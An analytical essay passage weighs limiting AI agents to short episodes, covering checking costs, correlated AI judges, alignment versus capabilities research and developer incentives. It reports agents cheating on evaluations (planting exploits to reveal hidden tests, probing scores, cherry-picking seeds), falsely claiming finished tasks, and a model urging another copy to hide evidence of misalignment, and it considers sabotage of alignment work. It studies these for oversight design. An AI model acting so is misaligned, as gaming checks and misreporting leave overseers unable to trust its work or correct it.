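With an automatic check that costs as much as 15 minutes of AI work, the best length for this agent is about two hours, and splitting the work into one-hour pieces would cost only 5% more. If the checker is a person whose time costs as much as five hours of AI work, the best length is about seven hours, and one-hour pieces would cost about two and a half times as much. If the agent's horizon grew fourfold, the best length would roughly double.

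Splitting work into very short pieces may not reduce failures. Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AIs. If that also holds for parts of a project, splitting 30 minutes of work into fifteen two-minute pieces gives the agent fifteen chances to fail instead of one.

### When repeating a piece does not help

Ord's model overstates the gain from splitting up work because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If each attempt instead succeeded at the rate implied by Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizons, the 48-hour project would take about 59 hours of AI work in one-hour pieces, 73 hours in four-hour pieces and 160 hours as a single piece. One-hour pieces would reduce the AI work by a factor of 2.7, compared with 15 in Ord's model. The project would need only three or four checks if done as a single piece.

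When the model can't do a piece, the integrator can at least find the problem if the pieces are short. An agent that normally completes 79% of four-hour pieces will fail the same one three times in a row by chance less than 1% of the time. After three failures, the integrator can reasonably decide that the piece is too hard and find another way to do it. She could conclude very little from three failures of the uncut project, since they would happen 82% of the time anyway.

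An unrestricted group can get much of the same gain by saving its work every few hours, checking each stage and going back to the last sound version after a fault, all while the agent keeps its memory of the project. Easier checking therefore raises the ratio of restricted to unrestricted output only if the unrestricted group would have checked too little.

Agents working on their own often check their work too little. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports a gap in the agent's own testing in 524 of 526 failed trials, although poor self-checking was the main cause of only 21 failures.

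### Checks that miss errors

Real checks let some faulty pieces through. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and m is the share of faulty pieces that the check misses, then

**chance that the finished project has no fault = (p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m))^(T/L)**

For the same project and agent:

| Share of faulty pieces missed | Uncut | Four-hour pieces | One-hour pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
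| 10% | 40% | 73% | 75% |
| 30% | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| 70% | 9% | 13% | 14% |

Splitting the project into short episodes helps a great deal if the checks are fairly good, but very little if they are poor. The table assumes that a checker misses the same share of faults in long and short work. Short results are probably easier to check well, so the real advantage may be larger.

People can be bad at finding errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. If an integrator did no better when checking short results, more than five in six projects would end with a fault, no matter how she divided the work.

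Adding AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, then n reviewers provide as much evidence as

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

independent reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine models was 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By the formula, no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise the panel's worth above 2.6.

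Other panels do somewhat better. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. But two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A fresh copy of the model that did the work may therefore share the blind spot that caused a mistake. The integrator would probably learn more from another company's model or from a check that runs the code.

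### What agents report about their own work

An integrator can't save time by trusting an agent's own account of a long task. METR says in its June 2026 progress report that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

METR could not determine GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A person who carries the notes between episodes has a chance to see such a message.

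The cheating may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than their length. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when tasks were hard, and long tasks tend to be harder. Shorter tasks should still reduce cheating, since a model can do more of them honestly. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, so this evidence is more about unreliable work than scheming.

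Agents also report success when they have failed. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific tasks, such as measuring from microscope images how quickly cells close a wound. An agent passed only if every required file, number and figure met the standard. Of 970 runs in Claude Code, 849 failed, and 641 of these failures (75.5%) ended with a message worded as if the task were complete. So did about 90% of the 121 successes. Of the runs that ended this way, therefore, 14.5% had succeeded, barely more than the 12.5% success rate of all runs.

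This measure counts completion language, so it may include messages that also admitted something was missing. Many failures were near misses. Completion language appeared in 61% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100, but in more than 78% of the failed runs that scored higher.

The rate of false reports varies with the work and the model. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of completion. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long patient-advocacy cases, and 32% of their clear claims of completion were false. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 88% of its claims correct.

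In the robot-handling tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, compared with 37% and 29% for two systems using Claude Opus. The software asked each agent to state whether it had succeeded. An integrator could add the same question to her task templates, though the Opus results suggest that the question alone is not enough to ensure that agents report their failures.

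In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs were still in progress at the 90-minute limit, and only 19% stopped early. An integrator would see immediately that a run had timed out, but would have to inspect a run that stopped early to find out what was missing.

Most of these studies don't compare long runs with short ones, and runs in *FrontierChallenge* averaged from about 20 minutes to just under two hours, depending on the system. Short episodes therefore don't make an agent's reports reliable, but they leave the integrator less to inspect when she ignores the report.

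*SkillHorizon* (2026) compares assignments of different sizes. As the workload grew, the average share of local goals that agents completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. In the ResearchOps environment, agents even completed fewer rounds of work when they had more to do. At the largest size, more than half of the failed runs that submitted an answer had most of their goals unfinished and tool calls left to use. A group using agents like these might get more done by splitting the same work into smaller assignments.

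### Judging the work or its results

An overseer can give a model process-based feedback, rewarding steps she approves of before anyone knows their consequences, or outcome-based feedback, rewarding measured results.

In Christiano's example of a coding AI, a business owner could read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions, and assign a reward before running the code. The AI would then gain nothing by tampering with logs or faking user reports.

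But the owner also misses faults that appear only in use, such as a crash when two customers order the last item at the same moment. Christiano was unsure how much this would handicap the AI, but he noted that running the code matters more when the engineer is better and the employer is less able to evaluate the engineer's decisions. Judging code without running it therefore loses the most when a model is much more capable than its overseer.

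It also doesn't prevent all gaming. A model can still earn reward with an explanation that makes the code seem better than it is, and a long discussion with the overseer gives the model more chances to persuade her.

The short-episode restriction allows outcome-based feedback only if the outcome arrives before the episode ends. For example, a model can run its code in a test environment, or train a small classifier and measure its score on new data. The restriction loses little on metric-driven tasks, where the score comes quickly, but in open-ended research the most informative results often come late. A lie detector may look excellent until another group tries it on a different model a year later. Even when results come early, a model can still cheat within the episode, as an agent in the MONA experiments did when it wrote the same test ten times.

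*FrontierChallenge* also gives some idea of how much a judge can learn from the process. Su and colleagues had AI judges grade 1,164 runs on qualities such as use of evidence and self-correction, without showing them the reference answers. Across the twelve systems, the average process grade and the average result had a correlation of 0.87, but within a single task the correlation averaged only 0.475. The process grades were a good guide to which systems were better, but a much weaker guide to which attempt at a particular task had worked, which is what an integrator needs to know.

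The judges could also see the output of the programs the agents ran. Someone who read only a plan or some code would probably predict the result less well.

### Pieces that pass and a whole that fails

The checked-chain calculation assumes that if every piece is right, the project is right. In *FrontierChallenge*, the best system averaged 87.9 out of 100 but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. In electrochemistry, one system averaged 94.9, yet no system fully completed any task. Some of this gap is due to strict marking, since missing one requirement was enough to fail a task.

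Agents can also make mistakes when they put the results together. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on workflows with 20 dependent subtasks. In 169 of 219 failures on its clean tasks, the agent made all the changes correctly but then submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. All but two of these failures came from two of the benchmark's simulated settings, so the problem may depend heavily on the type of task.

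The risk of a mismatch grows with the number of pieces that affect one another. Suppose any two interacting pieces have a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, for example because one run measures length in words and another in tokens. If each piece interacts only with the next, a project of 48 pieces has about a 5% chance of a conflict. If every piece interacts with every other, there are 1,128 pairs and the chance is 68%. Dividing the same project into 12 pieces would lower that chance to 6%. Work in which everything affects everything else is therefore better done in fewer, longer pieces.

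Current automated checkers seem better at finding faults within a single piece of work than mismatches between pieces. In studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira review, checkers with access to execution logs detected nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted, but fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code.

Errors in a project's framing are the hardest to catch this way. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formal proof in kinetic theory, the study of gases as moving particles, that Lean accepted because every step was valid. A human reviewer then noticed that the theorem was true only trivially, since the class of functions it referred to contained nothing except the zero function.

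The lie-detector project could fail in the same way. Fifty runs might correctly measure how well detectors catch lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, when the project was meant to study lies that models tell unprompted. Each result would match its specification, so checking the results one by one would not expose the mistake. A clear specification makes a task easier to check, but it can also keep the worker from seeing that the task doesn't serve the project.

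An unrestricted agent that knew the whole project might notice, but today's models are weak at this kind of judgement too. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The integrator can use a fresh episode to look for such errors. She gives it the original question and the combined results, but not her list of tasks, and asks whether the work answers the question. She would still have to consider the question herself, because in another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

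## Whether the restriction costs alignment research more than capabilities research

Errors of interpretation are a bigger danger in some kinds of research than in others, so the short-episode restriction won't reduce productivity by the same amount in every field. The most important comparison is between alignment research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

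In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. In the other, people use AI to get better at handling AI safely. He fears disaster if the first loop speeds up while the second still depends on slow, scarce human researchers.

A restriction could unintentionally make safety work fall behind capabilities research. Suppose that building the next generation of models and doing the safety work it needs would each take four years without AI, and that unrestricted AI cuts both to one year. If the restriction leaves capabilities researchers with three-quarters of that speed and alignment researchers with half, the model is ready after 16 months and the safety work after 24. Both fields are slower than they would be with unrestricted AI, but a developer could deploy the model during the eight months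 before the safety work is ready. If the losses were reversed, the safety work would be ready eight months before the model.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results:

- In metric-driven research, which he calls "number go up", they ask whether a precise score improved.
- In ordinary empirical research, or "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong.
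- In conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal proofs to rely on, so they can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on the skills it takes to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science but a weak one of judging conceptual work, where disagreements last for generations.

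The loss from short episodes also depends on how much of a project's history a worker needs and on whether an unrestricted agent could do the job at all. The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Kind | Task | Loss with today's agents | Loss if agents could do the whole task | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-driven | Alignment: make a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes | Small | Small | A fresh run can start from a log of methods and scores |
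| Metric-driven | Capabilities: train a small model in fewer steps | Small to moderate | Small to moderate | A log helps here too, but agents gain a lot from days of retesting |
| Metric-driven | Capabilities: try a change in a full-size training run | Small | Small | Computing time sets the pace, and a person can decide between runs |
| Ordinary empirical | Alignment: test whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere | Small | Moderate | Each experiment is short, but a surprising result needs several follow-ups |
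| Ordinary empirical | Alignment: trace the internal steps behind a model's false explanation | Moderate | Large | Each finding changes how to read the earlier ones |
| Ordinary empirical | Capabilities: find out why a large training run became unstable | Moderate | Large | Each repair may expose a fault that makes sense only in light of earlier repairs |
| Conceptual | Alignment: define agency precisely | Small | Large | Progress lies mostly in someone's understanding, which is hard to write down |
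| Conceptual | Alignment: judge whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe | Small | Large | The answer depends on how many separate results bear on one another |
| Conceptual | Capabilities: choose a research programme for three years | Small | Large | Nobody can score the choice until long afterwards |

The restriction does little harm to conceptual research today because agents do this work badly even when unrestricted, as Kirgis and colleagues found with open-ended questions. Alignment research involves more conceptual work than capabilities research does, so it has more to lose later.

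### Nine agents and a score

The best-known experiment in automated alignment research used a metric-driven task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

In the main test, a model had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The score was the

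**performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ideal score − teacher's score)**

where the ideal score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each started from a different, loosely described research direction, ran its own experiments and posted its findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97 within five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods. The gap is very large, even though the comparison favours the agents, which could invent methods and ran far more experiments.

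The agents worked for an average of about 89 hours each, although a single training run took less than two. Wen and colleagues did not test shorter sessions, but two observations from their development work suggest how an integrator could lose much of the benefit. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analysing than when they had no set procedure, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a full one. Results were also much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and an agent choosing its own next step would have changed course after the first bad sign.

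An integrator who reads each result before setting the next task can also change her plan. She would lose the most if she wrote all her tasks at the start of the week.

The experiment depended more on its score than on long sessions. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was right. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. On a coding version of the task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

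Some of the progress was real, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 454* that people's only meaningful role in the project was proposing research directions. But people also designed the score and had to keep repairing it. Wen and colleagues themselves expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move to designing evaluations that agents can do better on without gaming them.

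### The same work in fresh sessions

A follow-up in August 2026 comes closer to the short-episode restriction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten common faults to reduce in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Every attempt was a fresh session:

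1. The agent read a survey of the literature, a leaderboard of earlier methods and a file recording what it had already tried.
2. It chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others.

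For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. So for well-measured alignment problems, notes and scores can replace nearly all of an agent's memory. The written record seemed to matter. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the shared forum cut the agents' improvement from 23% to 17% of the maximum possible, and removing the literature survey cut it from 29% to 21%.

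The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven faults that these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The human baseline was also weak on three of the seven faults, where every human idea either damaged the model's general abilities or failed to improve its safety score.

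Agents ran 30 times with a human idea to start from and 30 times without one, and the idea made no clear difference. If this holds more widely, an integrator who chooses every task adds little to metric-driven alignment work and delays it. At 15 minutes per result, she would need 37.5 hours to oversee 150 attempts. That is nearly a working week, while the agents' search took two days at most. Reading the results in batches of ten, at 50 minutes a batch, would take her 12.5 hours.

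The strict restriction would require her to do this reading, but in the experiment each agent's file went to its successor with no person in between. Both experiments also used models with Anthropic's usual training rather than training limited to short episodes.

### Giving more alignment questions a score

Short episodes do little to slow work guided by a metric, so alignment researchers could reduce their losses by finding metrics for more of their questions. For example, a team that wants to know which documents to remove from a model's training data to make it safer could measure how much misbehaviour falls per thousand documents removed, and let agents try hundreds of filters. Researchers can also turn a question that isn't about improving anything into a search. To find out whether certain kinds of training make a model broadly misaligned, agents could build many training environments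 and look for the ones with the largest effect. If a thorough search found no example, that would be evidence that those kinds of training don't cause broad misalignment.

These searches give agents an incentive to cheat, as Wen and colleagues found. A team can keep its final test data where the agents cannot reach it, and can catch cheating by planting easy opportunities for it. Using several tests also helps. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

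In a test of the method on a more realistic model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of its usual alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But both the search and the final comparison used the same kind of audit, which is only a proxy for how a model behaves in use.

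### Where human judgement is systematically wrong

A high score is reassuring only to the extent that it tracks what people care about, and somebody has to judge how well it does. Bowkis, Buhl and their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this judgement could go badly wrong even if no research agent is scheming.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise because anyone can check the answer. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely but wrongly accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

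Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers cannot safely rely on later experiments, because the one that exposes an error may be the deployment of a dangerous model. They must instead study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately made deceptive, and decide what the results imply about the real system.

Individual results can contain errors. An agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so its remaining mistakes are the ones people miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

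People can also make errors when they combine sound results into a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and the model then passes ten studies. A safe model would always pass such a study, while a scheming one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every time. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. An evaluator who assumed the studies were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if each study was sound on its own.

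Short episodes help reviewers catch errors in individual results, since short work is easier to check. A fresh reviewer might well notice the revealing file name. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting a hard judgement is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they warn that some parts will remain hard, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately deceptive model reveals about the next real one.

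Combining the evidence is probably harder when research is split into short tasks. Ten long studies have 45 pairs that might share an assumption, while a hundred short ones have 4,950. The researcher combining the results can introduce a shared assumption herself by using the same task template for every run. An assistant that sees only its own task can't alert her that ninety others relied on the same definition of deception. Runs of the same model also share blind spots.

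She could ask a fresh run to list each study's assumptions and then look for ones that recur. This would catch the obvious overlaps, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that results can depend on one another in ways that comparing them in pairs does not reveal.

An unrestricted agent that had read all the evidence might spot more of these connections, but people would have no good way to check its conclusion. If it picked out the most important studies for them, they would have to trust its choice. A careful developer would therefore want people to assemble the safety case whether or not agents were restricted, so the restriction slows this step only a little unless someone finds a way to verify an agent's overall judgement.

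Bowkis and colleagues suggest a task that could help, in which one agent replaces a large collection of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, and a second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. A model might do this in one bounded run with a clear score, though a person would need months just to read the collection. A limit based on how long the work would take a person would rule out this task, but a limit on the model's running time might still allow it.

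### The case on each side

Capabilities research may lose more because its agents can work toward a score for days without anyone watching. The restriction would also limit what capabilities researchers can build. A developer who wants a model to complete month-long projects has to see how it performs on them and would probably want to train it on them, which the restriction forbids. Safety researchers have always had to rely on shorter tests, since nobody can give a model enough power to take over and wait to see whether it does.

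Alignment research may lose more than capabilities research because conceptual work depends on an understanding that builds up over months. Some alignment experiments also have to be long, since a researcher who studies what a model does in its second week of work has to run it for two weeks. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A sensible restriction would exempt long alignment experiments run in sealed environments.

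Suppose people must do 10% of capabilities research themselves, whatever the limit on AI task length. The table uses the earlier speed-up formula to compare this case with two possibilities for alignment research, under the same assumptions about human attention.

| Field | Speed-up with week-long runs | Speed-up with one-hour runs | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.1 | 52% |
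| Alignment, if people must do half the work under either limit | 1.9 | 1.6 | 86% |
| Alignment, if people must do 10% with week-long runs but half with one-hour runs | 6.0 | 1.6 | 27% |

In the first alignment case, the restriction hurts capabilities research more, because alignment research was already gaining less from AI. In the second case, long runs can do conceptual work that short ones cannot, and the restriction slows alignment research by nearly three-quarters. The first case is closer to the present. A developer should watch for signs of the second, such as long-running agents writing conceptual papers that convince sceptical experts.

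### Trusting a model with a year of research

If one view of what alignment needs is right, the restriction would greatly hinder alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (joshc, 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would almost surely kill everyone. The post suggests that people need not align such a system themselves. They might only need agents that reliably follow instructions on hard research projects, such as ones that take a person 12 months. Those agents would build others that people could trust with 24-month projects, and so on.

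A year's work is about 2,000 hours, or fifty times a one-week limit. A limit measured in human working time would rule it out as a single task, but if developers measured the model's running time instead, a fast enough model could finish within the week. Training the model on whole projects of that size would still reward it over much longer stretches of work than the restriction is meant to allow.

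In the discussion of the post, a reader, Vaniver, objected that reinforcement learning is only as good as its reward, and that the plan needs an overseer able to recognise sound alignment work. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem, which gets worse as projects get longer.

joshc suggests that many 12-month agents could together judge the work of one 24-month agent. If that works, developers could perhaps start much lower. Eleven doublings lead from a one-hour task to a one-year task. Each would need its own evidence that the new agent was trustworthy, and the last would produce the kind of long-horizon agent that the restriction rules out. The restriction would then be a temporary stage, useful while people gather that evidence.

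The opposing view is that much useful safety work is short. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher mainly by doing a lot of empirical work like today's, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. That work could then help with the conceptual part. For example, researchers can have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a judge who doesn't know the subject picks the right side. Each debate is brief and has a known answer, and thousands of them would show when the method is reliable.

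However, short tasks may not produce a large speedup. For AI to make alignment research five times as fast, people could do at most a fifth of the work themselves, even if the rest took none of their attention. If the rest takes as much attention as assumed earlier, that maximum falls to about 9% under a one-day limit. A one-hour limit would then rule out a fivefold speedup unless the integrator can handle many similar tasks in batches, which works much better for a thousand debates than for an attempt to define agency.

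Anthropic seems similarly divided, according to notes by David Africa, an alignment researcher. His impression is that the company likes replacing one expensive experiment on a large model with ten on weak models, but has doubts about splitting up tasks.

### One laboratory or all of them

A restriction that every developer follows has a different effect from one that a single laboratory adopts. In the first alignment case in the table, unrestricted AI speeds up capabilities research 3.2 times as much as alignment research. If all developers move to one-hour runs, the figure falls to 1.9. Capabilities progress slows sharply, while the alignment work that only people can do continues at the same pace, so more of it gets done before each new generation of models.

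If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its alignment researchers work at 1.6 times their unaided speed while its rivals' capabilities researchers still work at 6.0 times theirs, which raises the ratio between the two speedups to 3.7. The limit therefore widens the gap when only one cautious laboratory adopts it, although it narrows the gap when every laboratory does. In the second alignment case, the limit widens the gap from 1.0 to 1.9 if every laboratory adopts it and to 3.7 if only one does.

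The calculation for a single laboratory is somewhat too pessimistic, because alignment researchers elsewhere would still be working without the limit and might publish what they learn. The laboratory's own models would also be less likely to scheme. But its restraint would give the world little extra time, since its competitors would reach the next generation of models almost as soon as they would have anyway.

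A laboratory in this position might restrict agents in its capabilities work but let them run longer on alignment. This would protect the research it most wants to speed up, but it would also give agents the most freedom in the field where a scheming model has the strongest reason to interfere. Carlsmith points out that such a model could sabotage alignment research or withhold good ideas. A safer exception would cover only metric-driven alignment work with hidden final tests. Long runs already do well on this kind of work, and deliberate underperformance would at least show up as a low score if other models or people did better.

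## Whether developers would accept the restriction when agents already work for hours

Leading developers advertise how long their models can work without help. A developer that adopted the short-episode restriction would give up a capability that its customers already buy and that its own researchers use even more than customers do.

### What developers sell

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, describes an agent that can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Anthropic also recommends the model for research loops, in which an agent measures something, tries a change and measures again.

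Some customers report using long runs routinely. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. Anthropic also relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had done months of engineering work in days. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so these are examples of long runs going well.

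OpenAI sells similar abilities. *GPT-5.6* (2026) introduced a setting called ultra, which by default runs four agents in parallel on one task. *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, describes a change that reduces the loss of understanding during long sessions. Codex used to rely on summaries of its earlier work, which might omit why a repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep notes and search its earlier work for anything they missed. It can also ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The restriction would rule out private notes that a model carries from one task to the next.

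Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. If one company stopped selling long runs, its customers could therefore switch to the other at the same price per token.

Long runs also earn developers more money per request. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group wrote about 13 million tokens each. At $40 per million tokens, that would cost $520 per agent, while a 1,000-token answer would cost four cents. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to offer long runs, because a subscriber pays a flat fee no matter how much of the developer's computing capacity a run uses.

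### How long typical runs are

Most runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate data on Claude Code, found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

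A one-hour limit on running time would thus interrupt very few turns. But those turns matter out of proportion to their number, because an agent that runs for an hour works 80 times as long as one that runs for 45 seconds.

A limit on human-time task length would affect many more people. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for tasks that users gave to Codex. Virtualization Review (2026) gives the results for individual users in May 2026:

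| Estimated human time | Users who had made at least one such request |
|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | 80.6% |
| More than 1 hour | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 25.6% |

The share of people asking Codex for more than eight hours of work had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. That share includes anyone who made one long request among hundreds of short ones, and it doesn't measure whether Codex completed the work.

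OpenAI's staff rely on agents much more than its customers do. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That figure had grown by 88% since early April. Nearly 29% of employees had at least five agents working at once at some point that week.

Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports a conflicting figure from OpenAI, that more than 60% of users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues count only tasks in separate threads that overlap for at least 30 seconds, which may explain some of the difference.

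Demand for long runs will probably grow as people gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer stepping in when something looks wrong over approving every action. The restriction would instead make them stop and review at fixed points.

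### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. Post-training is the stage after a model learns to predict text, when a developer shapes its skills and behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely specified prompt to find suitable training settings, choose processors, launch the training script and check that everything was running.

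Jason Liu of OpenAI later said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. He thought this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is up to 160 hours of human work, four times a one-week (40-hour) limit.

The job would still divide fairly well into short runs. The agent could propose the settings in one run, launch the training in a second after a researcher had approved them, and check the first results in a third. If reviewing this work took the researcher a day, she would still save most of the four working weeks. So the Luna case shows that an agent can do valuable research work, but it is weak evidence that the agent needs a long episode to do it.

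The Decoder's account doesn't include how long Sol ran, how many corrections people made, or how the result compares with what the two researchers would have produced without it. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's safety report on the models, does not mention Sol's part in Luna's post-training. Outsiders would want to know this because a scheming model that controlled another model's post-training could try to pass on its own goals. There is no sign that Sol tried to do this.

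### Anthropic's account of AI building AI

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a broader account of a laboratory handing its research to agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real gain to be somewhat lower. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

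Anthropic doesn't separate the benefit of long runs from the benefit of having a good model at all. Its examples suggest that short runs could have provided a good deal of it:

- In April, Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That works out at about ten hours per repair, so many of them might have fitted within a one-day limit on human-time task length.
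- Claude found the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It took about two hours to do two or three days of human work. A one-hour limit on running time would have required one handoff in the middle, while an eight-hour limit on human time would have divided the search into two or three pieces.
- Claude has become much better at making a small training program run faster. The average improvement rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This is a metric-driven task, so a new run could continue from the fastest version so far.

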